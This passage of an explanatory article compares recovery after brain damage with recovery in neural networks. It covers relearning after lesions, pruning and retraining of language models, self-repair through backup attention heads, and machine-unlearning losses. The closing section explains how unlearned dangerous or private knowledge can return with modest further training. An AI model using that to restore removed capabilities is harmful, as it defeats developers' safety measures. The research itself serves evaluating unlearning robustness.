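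### Other abilities may pay for language

If one hemisphere has to support the functions of both, some abilities may suffer, which neuropsychologists call crowding. In Newport's study, the participants also judged whether a speaker sounded happy, sad or angry, which normally depends mainly on the right hemisphere. The stroke group scored 91 per cent and their siblings 93 per cent, again no significant difference. In the stroke group, the areas for sentences and for emotion overlapped less than they would if language had moved to the mirror-image position, so the two abilities seem to use partly separate areas of the hemisphere.

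People with more extensive damage do not always manage this so well. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (Bisten, Grün and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 people after surgery that disconnected one hemisphere. Patients counted as showing crowding if their verbal IQ was at least 10 points higher than their performance IQ, which measures non-verbal abilities. Those with crowding had a median verbal IQ of 85.5 and a median performance IQ of 64.5, while the others had medians of 71.5 and 73.5. The group with better language thus had worse non-verbal ability, and both groups were well below the population average of 100.

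Patients in the crowding group have a gap between the two scores by definition, so the gap itself proves little. The group also included people who had lost the use of the right hemisphere, and that damage could have directly reduced their non-verbal abilities. The more specific finding is that, among patients with only a right hemisphere, those with crowding had signs of stronger wiring in a major language pathway in that hemisphere.

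### Age at damage and choice of patients

The best-known cases probably give too favourable a picture of recovery. EG volunteered because she had an unusual brain and was doing well. Newport and colleagues excluded people who were born prematurely or had drug-resistant epilepsy or other conditions affecting the brain. This isolates the effect of the stroke, but many children who have strokes also have such complications. Makin and Krakauer note that most people who have a stroke around birth develop some lifelong disability.

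Earlier damage does not always lead to a better outcome. *From brain injury to classroom*, a review of childhood stroke, describes a study in which children who had strokes around birth had the lowest average IQ, about 92, while those who had strokes between one month and five years averaged about 95. Other studies found worse outcomes after later strokes. Some children seem normal before school but fall behind as the work gets harder, so an early test can miss a deficit that appears only when the child needs the ability.

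Children who lose the left hemisphere after learning to speak provide a more direct comparison with adults. Some have Rasmussen's encephalitis, a disease that inflames one hemisphere. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a series of 40 surgical patients in which language and verbal IQ were better after removal of the non-dominant hemisphere. In a smaller series, all six patients recovered a "normal" verbal IQ, defined as above 70, which is two standard deviations below average. So older children can regain language with the right hemisphere, though a verbal IQ just above 70 would hardly count as full recovery.

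Age has the opposite effect when the damage is in the cerebellum. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that early damage there causes more severe and longer-lasting language problems than later damage. The cerebellum may matter more for learning language than for using it afterwards, much as rats needed motor cortex to learn the lever routine but not to perform it.

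## Artificial networks damaged and then retrained on part of what they lost

Recovery is easier to study in an artificial network than in a brain, because the network does not recover without retraining. Researchers can also save the damaged network and retrain it repeatedly from the same starting point. Since the 1980s, they have tested whether retraining a network on part of what it lost also restores the rest.

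### Words that improved without practice

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described the effect in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986). Their network linked written words to meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 30 for features of meaning and 20 in between, and it learned 20 three-letter words. They gave each word a random set of features, so one word's meaning could not be used to predict another's.

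They damaged the trained network in several ways, such as adding random noise to its weights, and then retrained it. Its accuracy rose much faster than it had from a similar level during the original training, which is a form of savings. When they retrained it on only 18 of the words, it also improved on the two they had left out.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found the same effect after a different kind of damage. Their network learned 100 random pairs of patterns perfectly and then learned five new pairs, which spoiled its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, its recall of the other 50 at first improved almost as much. This happened even when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and tested the other 90.

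This happens because each weight helps to store many pairs. Retraining on some pairs pushes the weights back towards their old values, which the omitted pairs also depend on. A network that stored every pair in its own separate units would not show the effect. Hinton and Plaut warn that networks tend to use different units for unrelated items after enough training, so the effect may be weaker in a very well-trained network.

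### The geometry of a damaged unit

Hinton and Plaut explain the effect with a single linear unit, whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the unit has learned two items perfectly, and damage then adds a random disturbance δ to its weights. Its error on an input x is now δ · x, the sum of each component of δ times the matching component of x.

Retraining on the first item, x₁, changes each weight in proportion to that weight's input, so the weights can move only along the direction of x₁. They stop moving when the error on x₁ reaches zero. By then, retraining has removed the part of δ that lies along x₁ and left the rest unchanged.

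Take x₁ = (1, 0) and an omitted item x₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Let the two components of δ be independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Before retraining, the error on x₂ is 0.8δ₁ + 0.6δ₂, and its expected square is

0.64σ² + 0.36σ² = σ²

Retraining on x₁ reduces δ₁ to zero. The error on x₂ is then 0.6δ₂, with an expected square of 0.36σ². The expected squared error on x₂ has therefore fallen by 64 per cent, although x₂ was not used in retraining. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), a later mathematical treatment, also measures the effect as the error on the omitted items before retraining minus the error afterwards.

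This result is an average, and the error on x₂ can grow in a single case. If δ = (1, −1), the two disturbances nearly cancel, and the error on x₂ starts at 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Retraining removes one of them and leaves an error of −0.6, so the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.36. If δ is equally likely to point in any direction, full retraining on x₁ makes x₂ worse about 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the first small step of retraining. This difference illustrates Hinton and Plaut's finding that the benefit to omitted items fades as retraining continues.

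The benefit also depends on the angle between the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ were at right angles, retraining on one would not affect the other. The proportion of error removed does not depend on the size of the disturbance. The argument requires only that the disturbance moves the weights in a random direction from their correct values. Hinton and Plaut had at first assumed that the damaged weights must still be close to those values.

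A unit that never learned the two items behaves quite differently. Suppose its weights start at zero and the correct answers to x₁ and x₂ are unrelated random numbers, each with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Its expected squared error on x₂ also starts at σ². After training on x₁, it responds to x₂ with 0.8 times the answer to x₁, which has nothing to do with the right answer. Its expected squared error on x₂ rises to

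0.64σ² + σ² = 1.64σ²

The same training therefore helps the damaged unit and harms the untrained one. The damaged unit improves because its weights still contain the old solution, mixed with noise that retraining partly removes.

Hinton and Plaut also calculated how much retraining on some items improves the others. If the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, a small step of retraining on one item improves another, on average, by about a quarter as much as retraining on that other item directly. If 50 of 100 items are retrained, and an item gains 1 unit from its own retraining, each omitted item gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. Each retrained item gains 1 unit from its own retraining and 0.25 from each of the other 49, or 13.25 in total. The omitted items should therefore improve about 94 per cent as fast as the retrained ones at the start, which agreed well with simulations of simple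 networks.

### The place of the lesion and the choice of words

In these experiments the disturbance affected the whole network, whereas a stroke destroys some connections and spares others. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) tested whether the location of the damage matters. Plaut's longer 1996 article with the same title developed this work into a theory of rehabilitation.

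The network learned to turn the spellings of 40 short words into their meanings. One set of connections carried signals from the letters to an intermediate layer. Another set, in what Plaut calls the clean-up pathway, refined a rough first version of the meaning into the exact one. Plaut cut either 30 per cent of the letter connections or 50 per cent of the clean-up connections, and each lesion lowered accuracy to about 20 per cent. He then retrained the network on half the words.

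After clean-up lesions, accuracy on the practised words passed 90 per cent in fewer than 20 rounds of training, and accuracy on the omitted words rose from 20 to 68 per cent. After letter lesions, accuracy on the practised words took more than 40 rounds to reach the same level, and accuracy on the omitted words did not improve.

Plaut explains the difference by saying that some sets of connections have a more orderly task than others. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a correction that helps with "cat" will probably help with "dog". The letter connections' task has no such pattern, because "cat" and "cot" look alike but mean quite different things. Lesions to the connections between the intermediate layer and the meaning units gave a result in between, with omitted words improving about 24 per cent as much as practised ones.

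Plaut compares the network with EE, a postal worker who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall damaged the left side of his brain. In a study published in 1989, Coltheart and Byng chose 54 common words that he had misread and taught him half of them, using cards with pictures as reminders of the meanings. His accuracy rose from 44 to 100 per cent on the taught words and from 44 to 85 per cent on the untaught ones. His reading had been stable before the therapy, so spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain the improvement. Other patients relearned only the words they practised, and Plaut suggests this may be because their damage was closer to the part of the reading system that processes letters.

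Plaut also asked which words a therapist should choose. He created 100 artificial words, half typical, with meanings close to the average for their category, and half with more unusual meanings. After damage, retraining the network on the unusual words helped it more with the words omitted from retraining. Retraining on the typical words made it worse at the omitted unusual ones. Plaut's explanation is that the unusual words lie all around the category, so their average is close to the typical words, whereas the typical words are all far from the unusual ones.

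These results come from tiny networks with simplified word meanings, so they are a weak guide to therapy. But they show that testing a network on items left out of retraining can miss surviving knowledge. If Plaut had cut only the letter connections, or retrained only on typical words, he might have concluded that retraining restores only what the network practises.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

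In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied the question in three language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which date from 2019 or earlier and are very small by current standards. They first trained the models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news stories, then tried to remove the concept of a place name.

The researchers ranked neurons by the size of the difference between their average activity on words for places and their average activity on other words. They pruned the top half by setting those neurons' weights to zero, then retrained the model on the original task.

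They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses names or marks words that are not names. DistilBERT's score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two epochs, or passes through the training data, and to 0.928 after eight.

The place names also seemed to move between layers. Before pruning, the neurons that responded most strongly to them were most common in DistilBERT's last layer. After retraining, that layer's share had dropped from 22 to 9 per cent, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, had risen from 14 to 20 per cent. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift, and in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly across the layers. Some of this movement may be an artefact of the measure, which only ranks neurons against one another. Removing the highest-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layers, makes others rank higher even if they have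 not changed much.

The pruning also removed nearly all of DistilBERT's ability to do the whole task, not just its grasp of the targeted concept. Its score on place names fell by about 95 per cent, and its score on all names fell by 96 per cent.

Pruning the half of DistilGPT2's neurons that Lo and colleagues had picked as most important for place names lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The picked neurons were apparently less important to this model than neurons chosen at random. After eight epochs of retraining, the model with the targeted pruning scored 0.507, well above where it had started. It seems to have needed more training on the task even before it was pruned.

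### What larger models regain

Researchers have since pruned much larger models, mostly to make them cheaper to run. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics and programming versions of Qwen, a family of openly available models. They ranked each model's neurons by how much more active they were on its speciality than on general questions and conversation. Removing the most specialised 10 per cent or so destroyed the model's ability at its speciality but left its performance on the general tasks fairly stable. This damage was far more selective than in Lo and colleagues' experiment.

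However, their retraining results are for models that had lost the least specialised neurons, so they do not show whether a model can recover from losing the crucial ones. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved when the researchers removed about 35 per cent of the neurons in each of the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights.

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | After retraining | Share of loss regained |
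|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion weights | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
| Programming, 7 billion weights | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Programming, 1.5 billion weights | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |

The retraining was brief, with two passes through about 7,000 examples, so a longer course might have restored more.

Removing whole layers can do damage that is harder to repair. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the intact models had written. One Llama model recovered to about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but to only 63 per cent on tasks that required it to write out a solution, such as mathematics and programming.

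Shrestha and colleagues then gave the models a better chance of recovering by retraining all their weights on the same kind of school mathematics problem as in the test. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent.

Part of the lasting loss was in simple arithmetic. In one solution, a pruned model correctly worked out that it should multiply 32 by 6, but gave the result as 364. The retrained models did worse than the originals even on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where they only had to produce a single digit. Another model, which its developers had cut to half its layers and retrained on about 94 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), also remained poor at arithmetic. But it differed from the others in many ways, and its developers had reported better results after further stages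 of training. Shrestha and colleagues therefore do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

A higher score after retraining may also have little to do with the ability being tested. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found that most of the gain was in following instructions, which was also the first ability to decline under pruning. General training data even led to slightly better scores on specialist tests than specialist data did. A pruned model may retain the knowledge a test requires but fail to answer in the required form, in which case relearning how to respond would look like relearning the subject.

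### Telling old learning from new

A pruned model may regain an ability because traces of the old learning survive, because related neurons take over, or because the retraining teaches the ability again. These explanations can overlap, since new learning may cause the related neurons to take over.

New learning could account for much of the recovery Lo and colleagues saw. Their retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept afresh. It had also originally learned the task in only three epochs, so a near-complete recovery after two is not strong evidence that surviving traces of the earlier learning sped up retraining.

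Leaving some items out of the retraining helps to rule out new learning, and researchers now do this to test whether a model has really unlearned facts. It works less well for a general skill, because a model can get better at new problems by practising similar ones, even if it retains nothing from before. Siam and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tested their mathematics models on problems left out of the retraining data. Hinton and Sejnowski avoided it by pairing words and meanings at random.

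The evidence that related neurons take over comes mainly from what individual neurons respond to. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After pruning and retraining, it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and later to "Bronze" again as well. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to take on place names because they already represented something similar, but caution that the relationship is loose. Pruning the retrained model a second time (a double lesion) would be a better test. If removing the newly responsive neurons abolished the recovered ability, and removing equally active neurons elsewhere did not, the ability would probably depend on the newly responsive neurons.

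*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) uses a language model made up of many sub-networks called experts. The study damages some experts, freezes them so that they cannot change, and retrains the others. Any ability that returns must rely on the intact experts, although they might have learned it from the new data.

To detect traces of a lost ability in a network, researchers need to compare it with a network that never had that ability. *Lost but not erased* (2026) made this comparison using speech models that had learned a first language and then switched to another, like a child adopted abroad. When the researchers retrained these models on the first language, the models learned it faster than others that had never had it. The researchers then swapped layers between the two kinds of model. The difference in speed shrank most when they swapped the early layers, which process sounds before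 the model sorts them into the basic units of speech. So the models had kept something of the first language, mainly in those layers.

Traces of lost abilities can also fade. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) taught networks a set of artificial rules arranged in levels, then trained them on data that left some of the rules out. The networks soon stopped using the missing rules. Networks retrained at that point relearned the higher-level rules much faster than a network starting from random weights, but this advantage disappeared after much longer training without the rules.

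A network with random weights is an imperfect control because it also lacks the general skills the other networks had. But those networks presumably kept their general skills throughout the longer training and still lost their advantage, so the early advantage probably came from traces of the missing rules.

The pattern was different for the lowest-level rules. A new network learned them in very few steps, while the networks in which they had been suppressed took longer because they first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a network has kept nothing, since undoing the suppression can take as many steps as the retained knowledge saves.

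## Language models that compensate for an ablated component

The pruned networks in the last section recovered because researchers retrained them. Self-repair happens without retraining, while a language model computes the next word, so the result of an ablation reflects both the loss and the repair.

### Adding up a score

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result back, so the list is a running sum of the layers' contributions. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. At the end, a normalisation step divides the sum by a measure of its size, and the model converts the result into a score for every possible next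 token, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

Because the final list is a sum, researchers can calculate how much a head's own output adds to the score of the correct answer. This is the head's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the score when they ablate the head and let every later component respond. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct answer's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.4. Something later in the model must have made up the other 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect:

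self-repair = −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6

If the score had fallen by 1.3 instead, the result would be −0.3, which would mean that later components worked worse without the head.

Researchers commonly ablate a head in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which is simple but may disrupt later components that rely on its average output. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of texts, so it removes only what varies from one text to another. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on a different text. The model could really produce that output, but it can carry misleading information, so researchers usually average the results over several texts. The choice of method can change the result, much as silencing a brain area had different effects from destroying it.

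### Eight backups for three heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported discovering backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of examples, and the average difference across all examples was 3.56 points.

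Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Three of them, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The researchers mean-ablated all three, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences that had three unrelated names. These averages preserved the grammar but not which name had appeared twice. The gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5 per cent.

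When they searched again, they found other heads that now raised the right name's score directly, and called the eight most influential backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. So at least half of the backups were not exact spare copies of the heads they replaced.

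Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that had 7 billion weights and was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts.

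For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers that used the removed layer's output should work less well too. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. For layer 23 of 32, the direct effect on a prompt accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how much the rest of the model compensated.

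This shows that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout might have encouraged it in GPT-2. It also shows that the name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads, fits only some cases. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score of the most likely word and lowered it less after the ablation.

### Ordinary text

Tests on names and facts are narrow, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single attention heads while models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families processed ordinary text, a million tokens of it for most models. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because a head contributes little to most tokens.

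Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes ablating a head raised the correct word's score. For other heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in score. Rushing and Nanda identified several mechanisms that contribute to self-repair and concluded that it was unlikely to have a single explanation.

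### Three sources of repair

The simplest is the final normalisation. Suppose the running sum has a size of 10 and the correct answer has a score of 5, of which one head supplies 1. Ablating the head leaves 4. If the sum also shrinks from 10 to 9, the model now divides by 9 instead of 10, which enlarges whatever remains:

4 × 10/9 ≈ 4.44

The score falls by 0.56 instead of 1, so normalisation has made up for the other 0.44, although no other component has changed its output. In real models the sum often shrinks less. If it shrank by only 2 per cent, the remaining 4 points would gain about 0.08.

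The sum usually shrinks because components tend to push it in similar directions, particularly when they promote the same word. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one Pythia head, the sum shrank on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

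They estimate that normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because some percentages were so extreme that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100. They also describe normalisation as explaining up to about 30 per cent of the repair, which is a different quantity. In the first example, where the direct effect was 1.0 and the repair 0.6, a contribution of 0.3 would be 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the repair. Normalisation also scales all words' scores by nearly the same proportion, so it can restore the right answer's score without doing much to return it to the top rank.

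Ablation can also release suppression, because some neurons in the feed-forward layers partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons responsible differ between texts. For one Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effects on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

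Backup heads need a different explanation, because they do the missing job themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that information about an unfinished task stays in the running sum until some head acts on it. If an early head copies the name, later heads would not copy it again, but if researchers ablate the early head, the information would still be there for a later head to act on. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the running sum that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. The backups also copied names in some ordinary text without any ablation.

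Rushing and Nanda call this idea speculative, and it does not fit every head. The model does not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, perhaps because every text requires these jobs and the model has particular heads for them.

### Ablating the backups as well

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did the equivalent of a double lesion in GPT-2 small. On their sentences, removing the three name movers reduced the gap between the names' scores by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately.

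Ablating a backup also removes whatever it was already contributing. To isolate the compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs so the backups could not respond. The gap shrank by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 points the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated for the backups in turn.

Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method by ranking heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew after the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40 per cent, no better than guessing. So these backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding the normalisation fixed made the backups stand out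 even more, so normalisation is not the main explanation for them.

The method worked much less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of head, its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an account of how the model repeats earlier text worked better than adding random heads. It worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

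Ablating components together has also revealed dependence in other models that individual ablations missed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied ten small transformers that had learned to sort. Ablating certain components individually reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. The joint loss ranged from 10 points in one model to 73 in another, although the models differed only in their random seed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) examined five cases, also in small transformers, and found at least two components carrying the same information in each. In larger models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found redundant heads by grouping heads according to their weights and then ablating a whole group.

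Removing many components together might simply break the model, so a large drop in performance does not prove that the components were backing one another up. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating the heads and feed-forward layers important for one task hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original, largely because different tasks use many of the same feed-forward layers. Joint ablations therefore need controls, as double lesions in monkeys do. As a control, Gong and colleagues checked that removing their selected heads changed the model's predictions on unrelated text relatively little.

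### Several circuits for one task

Researchers who study self-repair look at what a model does after damage. Others have asked whether an intact model contains several different circuits for the same task. In this work, a circuit is a small set of connections between components that can do the task when researchers disable the other connections.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the naming task, penalising the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every example right. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections across the two. Two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance.

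Twenty circuits found in this way averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy but shared only 11 connections. Chen and colleagues infer that the task has no essential core. Yet those 11 connections by themselves were over 90 per cent accurate, and three of them alone were 86.7 per cent accurate. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the full task. The search succeeded only when they split the task into its two sentence patterns and looked for a separate circuit for each. The three connections therefore seem to be important, although other connections can substitute for them.

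Cutting any one of the three connections in the intact model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Single ablations would have missed this drop. The result is puzzling because the three connections form a chain, and cutting one link should stop whatever passes along it. Guessing between two names would give 50 per cent accuracy, so the double cut must have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

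The chain runs through head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had found to work against the right name in the intact model. In isolation, the chain may succeed by suppressing the name that appears twice. The intact model therefore may not rely on every circuit found this way. Chen and colleagues disabled everything outside a circuit by setting it to zero, which takes the model far from its normal state.

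Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the text. When the researchers searched for circuits using words of different frequencies, they found circuits with different connections. But each circuit worked about as well on words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared gave at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance.

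Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy, citing Edelman and Gally, but they attribute much of the variety to the search method. When several connections could each do a job, the method must keep one and discard the others, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps. Two circuits with different connections may therefore be overlapping samples of one larger mechanism rather than separate systems that could replace each other.

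### Switching on or letting go

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that switch on when the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no components switch on. They point out that an ordinary ablation compares only two states, normal and ablated, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that was responding in proportion to the loss all along.

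They tested this by changing a signal gradually. Four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between the normal one and the one they take for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They call the setting λ, which is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

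contribution = a + γλ

Suppose a is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. The unit contributes −0.3 normally, 0.2 when the signal is neutral and 0.7 when it is reversed. It follows the same rule in all three cases, even though its rising contribution makes it look like a backup taking over. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, as in this example. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2's naming task, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

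Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because replacing a signal with its opposite may not shrink the running sum the way removing it does.

The disagreement with Gong and colleagues may be smaller than it sounds. Their backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation and contributed more with each name mover removed, which roughly fits a sloping line. The model answers correctly because these components can supply the name, whether they switch on or respond continuously.

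Ahmad and colleagues offer their rule as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda doubted existed. One true-or-false task is not enough to establish that, particularly since they chose later units whose outputs were linked to words for truth or falsity. But there is separate evidence that components counteract one another in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

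Models learn this pattern during training. It was missing early on and had begun to appear in one model about a fifth of the way through. Ablating a layer would remove what the next layer normally corrects, which could account for some of the apparent repair. It cannot account for all of it, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads.

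### Degeneracy, redundancy or a by-product

Whether self-repair is a by-product of ablation depends on the mechanism. Repair by normalisation is a by-product, because it would occur even if no other component could do the missing job. The release of suppression is also largely a by-product. The suppressing neurons have a function in the intact model, possibly to prevent overconfidence, and the score recovers because they stop opposing the answer.

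Backup heads are the best example of degeneracy. They have different weights from the name movers and behave differently in the intact model, yet they can produce the same output when the name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues thought that training was unlikely to produce exact copies, but that heads with different functions across all text could look redundant on a single narrow task. This is close to Edelman and Gally's distinction between redundancy and degeneracy.

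Nobody knows why training produces this capacity. A finished model never loses a head in normal use, so backups seemed to McGrath and colleagues to waste weights. They conjectured that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda's account does not assume any benefit from coping with damage, since several heads might learn to finish the same task simply because each improves the model's predictions on some texts.

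Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best, and from tasks where researchers score a single word. A model writing a long answer could get one word wrong and correct itself later, or make a small error that spoils the rest. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their rule holds when models write longer text.

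## Unlearned knowledge that returns when training resumes

Self-repair restores some of a model's performance while its weights stay fixed, whereas machine unlearning changes the weights. Developers may use unlearning to remove private details, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. The surest way would be to train a new model without the material, but retraining a large model for every removal would cost far too much. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model, usually with a short period of extra training.

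Developers often update models with more training after unlearning, and anyone who downloads a model with open weights can train it for a new purpose. Several groups have found that fairly little further training can bring back much of what a model had apparently unlearned, even when the new training material does not contain it.

### Three ways to unlearn

Most methods need a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Training then reduces a single number, the loss, which usually has a term for each set. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes three widely used losses in this form. In the formulas below, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

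The oldest approach reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

loss = average over forget set of log p(y | x) − α · average over retain set of log p(y | x)

Reducing the first term makes the unwanted answers less probable, and reducing the second keeps the wanted answers probable. Researchers call this gradient difference, or gradient ascent if they leave out the second term. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the loss falls by another 2.3 every time an unwanted answer becomes ten times less probable. Training can therefore keep lowering that probability long after it is close to zero, and ruin the rest of the model.

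Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by comparing the model with a reference, usually the model as it was before unlearning. If p₀ is the reference model's probability, the loss on the forget set is

loss = (2/β) · average over forget set of log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

where β controls the shape of the penalty. With β = 1, the penalty for an answer starts at 1.39. It falls to 0.19 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. Since it can't fall below zero, there is little to gain from pushing further. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

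Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that one layer produces for a text x, and h₀(x) the list that the original model produced:

loss = average over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The double bars with a 2 denote squared distance. The direction u is random, and c sets how far to go along it. The first term pushes the activity for every unwanted text towards the same meaningless point, which later layers cannot use. The second term keeps the activity for other texts where it was.

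All three losses depend on what the model does with particular texts, so training can reduce any of them without removing the information from the model's weights.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. For example, if a method had removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, nobody could tell from the weights which year is correct. In the terms of the first section, the weights and the answer would share no mutual information.

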